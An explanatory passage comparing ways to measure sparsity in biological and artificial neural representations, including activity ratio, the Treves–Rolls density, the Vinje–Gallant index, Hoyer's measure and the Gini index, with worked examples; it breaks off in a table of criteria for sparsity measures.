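# How the sparsity of neural representations is measured, and whether sparser codes are more interpretable or more efficient

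## What does it mean for a neural representation to be sparse?

A neural representation is the pattern of activity with which a network, biological or artificial, encodes an input. It is sparse when only a few of the network's units are active for any one input, and different inputs activate different units. Neuroscientists developed the idea to explain how the brain encodes what the eye sees. Machine-learning researchers now apply it to the hidden layers of language models, hoping that sparsity will make the models easier to understand and reduce the computation they need.

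### Units, activations and stimuli

A unit is one neuron, meaning a cell in a brain or one coordinate of a hidden layer in an artificial network. Its activation is the number it outputs for one input. An artificial network computes this number directly, while in a brain, experimenters usually count the electrical impulses a cell fires in a short time window. A stimulus is one input to the system, such as an image or a sound. For a language model, it is a token (a word or a piece of a word) together with the text before it, since the same token produces different activations in different contexts.

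Suppose someone presents many stimuli and writes down every activation. The result is a table with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. Here is a tiny invented one:

| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Face | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Tree | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

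A row shows how many units one stimulus activates, so the dog's row shows that it activates two of six. A column shows how selective one unit is, and unit 5 responds to two of the four stimuli. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, drew a similar table to distinguish these two senses of sparseness. He pointed out that physiologists mostly had columns, because they could record one cell across many stimuli but found it very hard to record enough cells at once to fill in a row. In an artificial network, researchers can record the whole table.

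### The feed-forward block of a transformer

Much of the work on sparsity in language models concerns one component. A transformer, the architecture behind these models, carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. In its plain form the block computes

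y = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x)

where x is the token's vector and W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights. In the model that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, used as a baseline, x has 768 numbers and W₁ expands it to 3,072, one for each hidden unit. An activation function then acts on each of these numbers separately, and its outputs are the units' activations. Finally W₂ projects the 3,072 activations back down to 768 numbers. Each hidden unit has its own column in W₂, and the block adds up these columns, each multiplied by the unit's activation. A unit whose activation is zero therefore contributes nothing to the output.

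The function in the middle has to be nonlinear, because without it the two matrices would collapse into a single linear map, as *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) explains. Three choices matter here:

- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z
- SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

| z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
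|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

A ReLU unit outputs exactly zero whenever its input z is negative. GELU and SiLU multiply z by a factor that shrinks as z falls but never reaches zero, so their output is exactly zero only when z is zero. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, report that SiLU has a minimum of about −0.28, near z = −1.28. As z decreases further, the output rises back towards zero.

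The smooth functions are still closely related to ReLU. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) derives GELU as the expected output of a unit that passes on its input z with probability Φ(z) and otherwise outputs zero. SiLU is the β = 1 case of z · σ(βz), a family that *Searching for Activation Functions* (Ramachandran, Zoph and Le, 2017) calls Swish and that approaches ReLU as β grows. A SiLU network may therefore have many activations near zero but very few exactly at zero, so counting its active units requires a threshold for how close to zero an activation must be to count as inactive.

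One drawback of ReLU is that a unit can get stuck with a negative input for every stimulus and permanently output zero, like unit 6 in the table above. Such a dead unit encodes nothing but makes every row look a little sparser.

Most current language models use a gated version of the block, with three matrices instead of two:

y = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The gate and up projections each expand x to the hidden width, the gate's output scales the up projection's output unit by unit, and the down projection returns the result to the original size. Where the gate's output is zero, the product is zero regardless of the up projection's output. To offset the extra matrix, Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, which keeps the number of weights exactly the same.

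Shazeer's results bear on whether the field needed to give up exact zeros. On held-out text, the plain ReLU block reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 1.677. Replacing ReLU with GELU or SiLU in the plain block raised this slightly, to 1.679 and 1.683. Gating helped much more, lowering it to 1.636 with SiLU in the gate and 1.645 with ReLU. The difference between the two gated versions is about the size of the variation Shazeer saw among repeated shorter runs, so most of the improvement came from the gate rather than the smooth function. Shazeer offered no explanation for why gating works.

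The SiLU version, known as SwiGLU, still became more popular, and PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted it (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). In *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) describe the switch as a trade-off that gave better models but left no exact zeros to exploit. They also warn that training with ReLU from scratch risks permanently dead units.

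Gating also makes the term "sparse" ambiguous. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) distinguishes four vectors in a gated block: the input, the output of the up projection, the output of the gate, and the product of the last two. Each can be sparse to a different degree, so describing a gated model as "90% sparse" is incomplete without saying which vector was measured.

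### Local, sparse and dense codes

*Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) defines the term as representing each item by the strong activation of a relatively small set of units, with a different set for each stimulus. The paper places sparse coding between two extremes, which are the easiest place to start.

In a local code, each item has one or more units that represent nothing else. Foldiak and Endres compare it to a computer keyboard without the Shift and Control keys, where each key produces one character. The proverbial "grandmother cell", which fires only for one's grandmother, would belong to a local code.

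In a dense code, about half the units are active for each item. Földiák's example is ASCII, a binary code for characters. The letter E is 1000101, and all seven digits are needed to identify it. Codes with more than half their units active need no separate name, at least when units are simply on or off, because swapping "active" and "inactive" brings the fraction below half without losing information.

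A sparse code lies between these. Each item activates a small subset of the units, and the subsets may overlap, so one unit can help represent many items. There is no agreed threshold between sparse and dense codes. "Small" refers to the fraction of units that are active, which can still be a large number, since one per cent of a billion neurons is ten million.

In *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, Field (1994) describes a sparse distributed code as one in which all cells are equally likely to respond across the whole class of images, but each is unlikely to respond to any single image. The set of active cells must therefore change from stimulus to stimulus. A network in which the same five units respond to every stimulus and the rest never respond has few active units per stimulus, but it doesn't meet Field's condition.

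### Sparse activations, sparse weights and sparse data

In this literature, "sparse" can also describe a network's weights. Weight sparsity means that most connections are zero. After training, it is the same for every stimulus, whereas activation sparsity depends on the stimulus. Neither implies the other. A ReLU block with no zero weights can leave most of its units silent for a given token, and a unit with only three nonzero weights can be active for every token. Titles are a poor guide to which kind of sparsity a paper studies. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024), for example, is about removing weights from gated blocks, which is weight sparsity.

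Mixture-of-experts models have a coarser kind of sparsity that is related to activation sparsity. They split the feed-forward block into many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *Stochastic activations* (2025) classes this as sparsity by design. The two kinds of sparsity are fairly similar, since one can read the gate of an ordinary gated block as a router over single hidden units, an observation Lomeli and colleagues take from earlier work.

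Sparsity can also be a property of the data. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, conjectured that natural images have "sparse structure", meaning that any given image can be described by a few descriptors from a large set. Data can have this structure even when few of the input values are zero. For one artificial test set, they built images by adding together a few striped gratings. The stripes spread over the whole image, so the pixel values are not sparse, but a short list of gratings describes the image completely. A code captures this sparsity only if its units match the gratings, and their learning algorithm recovered them.

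It follows that a code is sparse relative to some set of inputs. Graham argues in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning* that no code is sparse for every possible input, and that a code suited to natural scenes will handle random noise badly. Measured sparsity therefore depends on the stimuli the experimenter chose.

### From Barlow to language models

The idea of sparseness grew out of Barlow's (1961) proposal, in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, that the relays between sense organ and cortex recode their messages to use as few nerve impulses as possible while losing little information. His smallest example has two nerve fibres coming in and two going out. Each fibre either fires or stays silent, so there are four possible inputs and four possible outputs. To use the fewest impulses, the relay assigns the most common input to the output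 with no impulses and the rarest to the output in which both fibres fire, so impulses are used mainly for unexpected inputs.

Barlow then speculated, admittedly for entertainment, that at the highest level very few units, perhaps only one, might be active at any instant. He defended this by comparing the brain to a writer, who can evoke a complex scene by choosing about four words a second from a vocabulary of about ten thousand. A brain that chose one cell out of a million every tenth of a second could express far more. Graham dates the introduction of sparseness to a 1972 paper by Barlow, but Barlow had already described the extreme case in 1961.

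Theorists were also interested in sparse codes for their role in memory. In *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, Rolls and Treves (1990) examined when sparse patterns let a network store more associations.

Field related sparseness to the statistics of the natural world. In a sparse distributed code, all the cells are kept but each is rarely active. He contrasted this with compact coding, which represents the input with as few cells as possible, as principal components analysis does. He tested the proposal on 55 calibrated photographs of natural scenes by measuring the kurtosis of simulated cells' responses, which is high when most responses are near zero and a few are large. Kurtosis peaked when the simulated cells had the same bandwidths as cells in the mammalian visual cortex.

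Field had to put those cells in by hand. Two years later Olshausen and Field let them emerge. They described each image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions, φᵢ, with coefficients aᵢ, and searched for the functions and coefficients that minimise

(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ · Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

Here σ is a scaling constant, and S is a penalty, such as the absolute value, that is larger when activity is spread over many coefficients than when it is concentrated in a few. The number λ sets the weight of sparseness relative to accuracy. Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. The functions became small, oriented, edge-like patterns, much like the stimuli that best drive simple cells in the primary visual cortex. Principal components analysis does not produce such patterns. The experiment showed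 that accuracy and sparseness together are enough to produce them, but it could not show that the brain gets them the same way. It also left other properties of simple cells unexplained, such as their preference for a direction of motion.

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret language models, are trained with the same two aims, but on a model's activations instead of image patches. Sparsity can also emerge in networks that weren't explicitly trained to be sparse. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Li and colleagues that feed-forward blocks with ReLU become sparse across architectures, depths and kinds of data.

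### Three claims about sparse codes

Enthusiasm for sparse codes rests on three claims, which need separate tests.

One claim about sparser codes is that they are easier to interpret, because when only a few units are active for a stimulus, an observer might be able to say what each of them stands for. Földiák pointed out that sparsity alone does not guarantee this. A code that assigns each item a random handful of units can be exactly as sparse as one in which each unit stands for a meaningful feature, yet an observer can learn nothing from its units except which item is present. The claim therefore has to be that, empirically, the processes that make real networks sparse also tend to give their units meanings.

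Another claim is that sparser codes are more efficient. *Sparse coding of sensory inputs* (Olshausen and Field, 2004) lists saving energy among the advantages for a brain, which spends energy on every impulse. A computer saves work only if it identifies the zeros before multiplying and has software and hardware that can skip those multiplications.

The last claim is that sparser codes generalise better, meaning that what a network learns from some stimuli carries over to new ones. Szatkowski and colleagues cite work that links activation sparsity to better generalisation in simple networks, but Foldiak and Endres count good generalisation among the possible strengths of dense codes, because a local code, the sparsest kind, carries nothing over from one item to the next.

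## How are activity ratio and average density calculated?

Testing these claims requires a measure of sparsity, and the simplest approach is to count active units. This means deciding, for each activation, whether the unit counts as active. A ReLU unit is active whenever its output is above zero. For biological neurons, Foldiak and Endres describe two options: use time windows so short that each can hold at most one impulse, or count impulses over a longer window and apply a threshold. In each case, the result is a table of ones for active units and zeros for inactive ones.

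Let xₖᵢ be 1 if unit i is active for stimulus k and 0 otherwise, with N units and K stimuli. The activity ratio, Földiák's term, is the fraction of units active for one stimulus:

dₖ = (1/N) · Σᵢ xₖᵢ

The average density is the mean of the activity ratios over all stimuli:

D = (1/K) · Σₖ dₖ

The activation frequency belongs to a single unit, and is the fraction of stimuli for which that unit is active:

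fᵢ = (1/K) · Σₖ xₖᵢ

Here are all three for an invented network with five units and four stimuli:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Activity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Stimulus 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Stimulus 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Stimulus 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Activation frequency** | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | **0.35** |

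The mean of the last column is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.35. The mean of the bottom row is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/5, which is also 0.35. The two always agree, because the order of summation makes no difference:

D = (1/K) Σₖ (1/N) Σᵢ xₖᵢ = (1/NK) Σₖ Σᵢ xₖᵢ = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/K) Σₖ xₖᵢ = (1/N) Σᵢ fᵢ

Both averages are the number of ones in the table, seven, divided by the number of entries, twenty. Földiák wrote that the average over stimuli and the average over units must be equal. Földiák and Endres later added that this requires a linear measure, meaning one that averages something computed for each entry separately. Counting ones meets this condition, but several popular measures for graded activations do not.

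Multiplying the activity ratio by N gives L0, the number of active units. In the example, L0 is 1, 2, 2 and 2. The mean is 1.75, which is also the sum of the five activation frequencies. L0 is a poor measure of density unless the width of the layer is also given, since 50 active units are 5% of a layer of 1,000 but 0.05% of a layer of 100,000.

### Which units and which stimuli count

In the table, unit 1 is always on, unit 5 is dead, and the other three units are each active for one stimulus in four. No unit is active about a third of the time, though the average density of 0.35 might suggest it. Units 1 and 5 don't help to tell the stimuli apart, and without them the density is 3/12, or 0.25.

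Dropping only the dead unit raises the figure instead, from 0.35 to 7/16, or about 0.44, although the network encodes exactly what it did before. Brain recordings have this problem because, as Földiák noted, physiologists move on to the next cell when they cannot find a stimulus that drives the current one, so nearly silent cells tend to be missing from the data. In an artificial network, every unit can be included, and a histogram of activation frequencies would show both the always-on and dead units.

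Foldiak and Endres define average density as an expected value, so common stimuli should also count for more than rare ones. If stimulus 1 made up seven of every ten presentations and the other three stimuli made up one each, the average density would be 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26. A code that gives common inputs the fewest active units, as Barlow advised, will therefore have a lower average density on a natural stream of inputs than on a list in which each distinct input appears once. For a language model, the equivalent choice is between averaging over running text and over a list of distinct tokens.

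### Densities above one half

For on-off units, swapping every one and zero in the table changes the density from D to 1 − D but loses no information, because a second swap restores the original. Foldiak and Endres therefore let the average fraction range only from near 0 to about 1/2.

The swap has to follow a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the stimulus. If someone flipped only the rows in which more than half the units were active, 01111 would become 10000, making it indistinguishable from the response to a stimulus that had originally produced 10000.

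Inverting a single unit for all stimuli, however, keeps different patterns different. Inverting unit 1 in the worked table changes the four patterns to 00000, 01000, 00100 and 00010, and lowers the density from 0.35 to 0.15. Inverting every unit that is active for more than half of the stimuli gives the lowest density this kind of relabelling can reach.

A network with a density of 0.9 carries as much information as the same network with its active and inactive states swapped, which has a density of 0.1, but it takes more energy or computation to run. A neuron that fires nine-tenths of the time uses energy for those impulses, and a computer can skip a multiplication only where the stored number is zero.

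### The Treves–Rolls density

Counting treats an activation of 0.01 and an activation of 10 as the same. To describe graded firing rates in the temporal cortex of macaques, Rolls, Treves and colleagues (1997), in *Information in the Neuronal Representation of Individual Stimuli*, used a measure that they trace to work on how many memories a network can store, including Treves and Rolls (1991), in *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?* It is the squared mean activation divided by the mean squared activation:

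a = (Σᵢ rᵢ / N)² / (Σᵢ rᵢ² / N)

Here rᵢ is the activation of unit i, which must not be negative. Suppose k of the N units have the same activation c and the rest are silent. The mean is kc/N and the mean square is kc²/N, so

a = (kc/N)² / (kc²/N) = k/N

The strength c cancels, so a equals the activity ratio, k/N. If the active units differ in strength, a falls below k/N, because squaring gives the strong ones more weight. In the invented table at the start of the discussion of units and stimuli, the dog activated two of six units, at 2.1 and 0.7. Its activity ratio is 0.33, but its Treves–Rolls density is 0.27, which is what 1.6 equally active units out of six would give.

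The lowest possible value is 1/N. Multiplying out (Σ rᵢ)² gives Σ rᵢ² plus products of pairs of activations, and none of those products can be negative. So (Σ rᵢ)² is at least Σ rᵢ², and dividing by N · Σ rᵢ² gives a ≥ 1/N, with equality when a single unit is active. The highest value is 1, when all units are equally active. To see this, write μ for the mean activation and σ for the standard deviation. The mean square is μ² + σ², and therefore

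a = μ² / (μ² + σ²) = 1 / (1 + C²), where C = σ/μ

*Representation Learning using Event-based STDP* (2017) gives the measure in this second form. It makes the value for exponentially distributed activations easy to find. An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so C = 1 and a = 0.5. Some other shapes are useful for comparison:

| How the activations are distributed | a |
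|---|---|
| All equal | 1 |
| Spread evenly from zero to a maximum | 0.75 |
| Becoming steadily rarer up to a maximum | 0.67 |
| Exponential | 0.5 |
| Half equal, half zero | 0.5 |
| ReLU applied to standard normal inputs | 0.32 |
| One unit active | 1/N |

The values 0.75 and 0.67 come from *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain* (Rolls and Treves, 2011). The ReLU value is 1/π, while the activity ratio in that case is 0.5, so the two measures can differ substantially. Two rows of the table share the value 0.5 but describe very different codes. In one, half the units are silent, while in the exponential case practically every unit is at least slightly active. Foldiak and Endres use the exponential as a reference point, with lower values for distributions that are more peaked at zero and have a heavier tail.

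The same formula measures how selective one unit is when applied down a column, with stimuli in place of units. A value near 1 means the unit responds about equally to every stimulus.

Berkes, White and Fiser point out in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* that multiplying all activations by a constant leaves the Treves–Rolls density *a* unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. This makes the measure sensitive to background firing. For example, a neuron that fires 10 times a second for one stimulus out of a hundred and once a second for the other 99 has a Treves–Rolls density of 0.60, even though its activation frequency is 0.01 with any threshold between 1 and 10.

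*Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014), on cells in the medial temporal lobe, constructs a counterexample of this kind and calls the measure potentially "very misleading". The objection is sound for raw firing rates, but subtracting the background rate first largely resolves it, lowering *a* to 0.01 in the invented example. Rolls and Treves also make this correction, which lowered *a* from 0.69 to 0.19 for one neuron with a background rate of 20 impulses a second. Two published values are comparable only if both papers treated the background in the same way.

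*Two-population model for MTL neurons* also argues against reporting only an average over neurons, because the average describes neither of the two groups in the data. Single-neuron values of *a* were most often below 0.1, with a second peak close to 1, probably from interneurons, which mainly regulate their neighbours.

If no unit is active, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Berkes and colleagues discarded the time bins in which no neuron fired, which is reasonable but leaves the moments when the activity ratio is lowest out of the average.

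### The Vinje–Gallant index

Many papers report a rescaled version in which high values mean sparse. Vinje and Gallant, in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded neurons in macaques while showing them films that imitated the changing view of an animal looking around a natural scene. They computed a for each neuron across the frames of the film and converted it to

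S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

where n is the number of frames. Since a cannot fall below 1/n, the largest possible value of 1 − a is 1 − 1/n, and the division stretches the scale to run exactly from 0 to 1. A neuron that responds equally to all frames scores 0, and one that responds to a single frame scores 1. The formula also works across units, with n as the number of units. The dog's row has S = 0.73/0.83 = 0.88.

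When n is in the thousands, the denominator is almost 1, so S is almost equal to 1 − a. The rescaling has a larger effect when n is small. S is 1 whether one unit out of four is active or one out of four thousand, although a is 0.25 in the first case and 0.00025 in the second.

### Population and lifetime sparseness

These formulas measure population sparseness (how few units respond to one stimulus) when applied to a row, and lifetime sparseness, or selectivity (how few stimuli one unit responds to), when applied to a column. Berkes and colleagues use the Vinje–Gallant index for both measures in their recordings from the visual cortex of ferrets and rats. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* also uses the index for both, but applies it to the units of a model.

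Because the two kinds of sparseness are calculated so similarly, it was easy to treat them as interchangeable. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) observe that both experimenters and modellers seemed to do so until Willmore and Tolhurst (2001) drew attention to the distinction. However, in their 1990 paper on memory, Rolls and Treves had equated the two only for stimuli that together activate neurons spread evenly over the network.

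Perfectly correlated units are the clearest counterexample. If fifty units all output 10 for one stimulus and 0.1 for each of the other 99, every unit is highly selective, with a Treves–Rolls density of 0.04 across stimuli. But all fifty have the same activation for any given stimulus, so the density across units is 1, the maximum.

Average density does not reveal the problem either. With a threshold of 1, the activity ratio is 1 for the first stimulus and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.01, which looks very sparse. The problem is visible only in the activity ratios for individual stimuli. Foldiak and Endres use perfectly correlated units to explain why a learning algorithm needs more than a penalty that makes each unit selective. The algorithm also needs to reconstruct its input accurately, and fifty copies of one unit carry no more information than the original.

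A population can also look sparse even though no unit is selective. This happens when the same few units respond to every stimulus, an arrangement that Field's definition rules out.

Willmore and Tolhurst tested how closely population and lifetime sparseness are correlated in several biologically inspired schemes for encoding natural images. Their three measures of population sparseness (kurtosis, the Treves–Rolls measure and a count of active units) agreed closely. Lifetime kurtosis, the usual measure of lifetime sparseness at the time, was uncorrelated with population sparseness across the schemes.

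Codes built from small, edge-like filters, which many researchers considered the model of a sparse code, had high lifetime kurtosis but rather low population sparseness. Principal components had the highest population sparseness, although Field had presented that method as the opposite of sparse coding.

Differences in scale between units probably explain much of the strange result for principal components. Most of the variation in natural images lies in a few coarse patterns, so the units for those patterns have large outputs for almost every image and the rest have small ones. A row then contains a few large numbers and many small ones, as it would in a sparse code, but the large numbers are nearly always in the same columns. This is a reason to put units on a common scale before computing population sparseness, as Berkes and colleagues do by dividing each neuron's firing rates by their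 root mean square over time.

Foldiak and Endres write that the average values across units and across stimuli will be equal if the units are statistically independent. The units also need similar scales. For example, if one unit always outputs 1 and another always outputs 10, they are independent and each has a lifetime a of 1, but the population value is 0.60. Rolls and Treves discuss data from 29 neurons in the temporal cortex, in which every neuron's rates were first scaled to the same mean. The two averages were then both 0.77.

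Rolls and Treves call such a match "weak ergodicity", a term adapted from statistical physics, and take it as a sign that the neurons respond independently. The match alone is weak evidence of independence, because on-off units produce equal averages even when they are strongly correlated, as long as no row or column of the response matrix is entirely zero. The correlation between pairs of neurons is a more direct test, and it averaged only 0.049 in this sample.

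Lifetime sparseness is also a poor guide to energy use, because doubling every firing rate doubles the number of impulses but leaves the activity ratio *a* unchanged. The formula therefore doesn't support the assumption that codes with high lifetime sparseness need few impulses, which *Sparse coding in striate and extrastriate visual cortex* (Willmore, Mazer and Gallant, 2011) identifies as common. Berkes and colleagues nevertheless connect lifetime sparseness with a code's energy use, though mean firing rate would be a more direct measure.

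### One word, opposite scales

A higher "sparseness" value can mean a denser or a sparser code, depending on the paper. Foldiak and Endres use the term for the average fraction of active units, so a denser code has a higher sparseness. Rolls and colleagues use it for *a*, which reaches its maximum of 1.0 when a neuron responds equally to everything. In *Population imaging at subcellular resolution supports specific and local inhibition*, a study of smell, a "lifetime sparseness" close to 1 likewise means that all the odours activate the cell. Berkes and colleagues give sparser codes higher values, both on the Vinje–Gallant index and on "activity sparseness", which is one minus the activity ratio. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) also uses this direction, defining "lifetime sparsity" as the average fraction of stimuli for which a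 unit is inactive.

Sometimes the same paper treats both high and low values as sparse. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) defines "sparsity %" as the percentage of units above a threshold, and also uses a rescaled Treves–Rolls index that is high for sparse codes. It reports that both measures show sparsity increasing as the network gets wider. As defined, however, a higher "sparsity %" would mean a denser code, so either the formula or the interpretation must be reversed. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* describes its population index as the proportion of units active for a stimulus, but on its scale 0 is a dense code and 1 is a local one.

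Here is what four of these definitions give for the worked table of four stimuli and five units:

| Work | Term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Foldiak and Endres | Sparseness | 0.35 |
| *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* | Sparsity % | 35% |
| Berkes and colleagues | Activity sparseness | 0.65 |
| *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* | Lifetime sparsity | 0.65 |

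"Density" is safer, but it is also ambiguous. In work on sparse autoencoders, it often means the activation frequency of a single latent, which is the fraction of tokens for which that latent is active. An autoencoder with 16,000 latents and an average L0 of 80 has an average density of 0.005, but one of its latents can have a density of 0.3 if it is active for three tokens in ten.

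## Which measure works when activations are graded or never exactly zero?

Suppose five units have the activations (10, 1, 1, 1, 1). None is zero, so the activity ratio is 1, the highest possible density. But the first unit accounts for 10/14, or 71%, of the total activation, and most people would call this vector fairly sparse. Measures that take the size of each activation into account give a sparser result. The Treves–Rolls density is 0.38. Hoyer's measure and the Gini index, two common indices that are 0 when all units are equally active and rise as activity becomes more concentrated, are 0.70 and 0.51.

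Most current language models are in this position, because their SiLU and GELU units almost never output exactly zero.

### Counting above a threshold

The obvious fix is to count only activations above a threshold ε. With ε = 0.5, all five units in the example are active and the density is 1. With ε = 2, only the first is active and the density is 0.2. Any threshold from 1 to just under 10 gives the same density, but only because the example has a wide gap between large and small activations. If activations instead decrease gradually from large to small, the count varies with ε.

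With a fixed threshold, the count of active units also depends on the scale of the activations. If another layer has the same pattern with activations three times as large, (30, 3, 3, 3, 3), a threshold of 2 counts five active units instead of one. Setting ε as a fraction of the largest activation solves this, but then a single extreme value changes the threshold for every other unit. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, regard the dependence on ε as a serious drawback. This dependence matters less when something outside the data fixes the threshold, such as the known noise level of a recording.

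### L1, kurtosis, Hoyer and Gini

The alternative is to use the sizes of the activations. As before, rᵢ is the activation of unit i out of N, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If some activations are negative, as SiLU outputs can be, all the measures except kurtosis use absolute values. Otherwise, two strongly active units with activations of 3 and −3 would cancel and give a Treves–Rolls density of zero.

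| Measure | Formula | Value for (10, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of rᵢ that are not zero | 5 |
| Thresholded L0, ε = 2 | number of rᵢ above ε | 1 |
| L1 | Σ rᵢ | 14 |
| Kurtosis | (1/N) Σ ((rᵢ − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3 | 0.25 |
| Hoyer | (√N − Σ rᵢ / √(Σ rᵢ²)) / (√N − 1) | 0.70 |
| Gini | 1 − 2 Σₖ (r₍ₖ₎ / Σ rᵢ) · (N − k + ½)/N | 0.51 |

L1 is the total activation. It is a popular training penalty because it changes smoothly as activations shrink, while L0 stays constant until an activation reaches zero and so gives a learning algorithm no gradient to follow. But L1 is a poor measure of how sparse a finished network is. Five units at 2.8 each also have an L1 of 14, and halving every activation halves L1 without making the pattern sparser.

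Field used kurtosis to measure sparsity in his simulated cells. Foldiak and Endres doubt that it suits activations that cannot be negative, since researchers had studied it only in model neurons whose responses could take either sign. The vectors (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) support their doubt. Both have a kurtosis of 0.25, although the first has one active unit and the second has four, because kurtosis is the same whether the one unit that differs from the rest is active or silent.

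Hurley and Rickard use a version of kurtosis that does not subtract the mean, Σ rᵢ⁴ / (Σ rᵢ²)². It has different values for those two vectors. But when k units are equally active and the rest are silent, its value is 1/k, so silencing half of 1,000 active units only raises it from 0.001 to 0.002. In their simulations, it rose steeply only when the vector was already close to its sparsest.

Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, needed a measure that he could set in advance, as a target for an algorithm that breaks data into additive parts. His formula gives 0 when all units are equally active and 1 when only one is. It is the Treves–Rolls density on another scale. Since a = (Σ rᵢ)² / (N Σ rᵢ²), the ratio Σ rᵢ / √(Σ rᵢ²) equals √(Na). Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by √N gives

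Hoyer = (1 − √a) / (1 − 1/√N)

The Vinje–Gallant index is (1 − a) / (1 − 1/N), which is Hoyer's expression without the square roots. For a fixed number of units, *a*, Hoyer's measure and the Vinje–Gallant index all rank vectors by sparsity in the same order, so reporting all three adds no information beyond reporting one. Their values can still differ. In a very wide layer with 1% of its units equally active, the Vinje–Gallant index is about 0.99 and Hoyer's measure is about 0.90.

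The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. In the formula, r₍₁₎ is the smallest activation and r₍N₎ the largest. The index is based on a curve that shows the share of total activation coming from the weakest 10% of units, the weakest 20%, and so on. If all units are equally active, the curve is a straight diagonal. The Gini index is twice the area between that diagonal and the actual curve. Its maximum is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.8 for five units, so the example's 0.51 is about 64% of the maximum.

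The Gini index and 1 − a both equal 1 − k/N when k of the N units are equally active and the rest are silent. They differ only when the active units vary in strength.

### The effective number of active units

Just as L0 is N times the activity ratio, N times *a* is a graded count of active units:

N·a = (Σ rᵢ)² / Σ rᵢ²

For (10, 1, 1, 1, 1), N·a is 196/104, or 1.88, so the vector is as concentrated as one with slightly fewer than two equally active units. Lopes (2015), in *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, recommends this measure for signals whose entries are never exactly zero. It never exceeds L0, doesn't depend on scale, and changes only slightly when the activations change slightly. If one unit outputs 10 and four others go from 0 to 0.001, L0 rises from 1 to 5, while N·a rises from 1 to 1.0008.

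Lopes derives it from a family of measures that treat each unit's share of the total activation as a probability and then ask how many equally likely outcomes would be as uncertain. Ecologists use the same mathematics to count the effective number of species in a community. The family has a parameter q, which controls how much the small activations count:

| q | Formula | Value for (10, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
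|---|---|---|
| 0 | L0 | 5 |
| 1 | exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares | 2.70 |
| 2 | N·a | 1.88 |
| ∞ | total activation / largest activation | 1.40 |

*The Effective Number of Nonzeros* (2026) recommends q = 1, which gives more weight to weak units than *a* does. No value of q is correct in general. The choice depends on how much weak units should count together, and a wide layer can have many of them. If one unit is at 10 and 10,000 others are at 0.01, L0 is 10,001, N·a is about 120, and the effective number at q = ∞ is 11.

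### Six tests for a measure of sparsity

Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures using six criteria with finance-themed names. Four are adapted from the economist Dalton's work on inequality, and two come from later work on speech signals. The examples below start from (0, 1, 3, 5), for which 1 − a is 0.42, the Gini index is 0.47 and Hoyer's measure is 0.48.

| Criterion | Example | Sparsity should | 1 − a | Gini | Hoyer |
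|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood: move activation from a stronger unit to a weaker one | (0, 2, 3, 4) | fall | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
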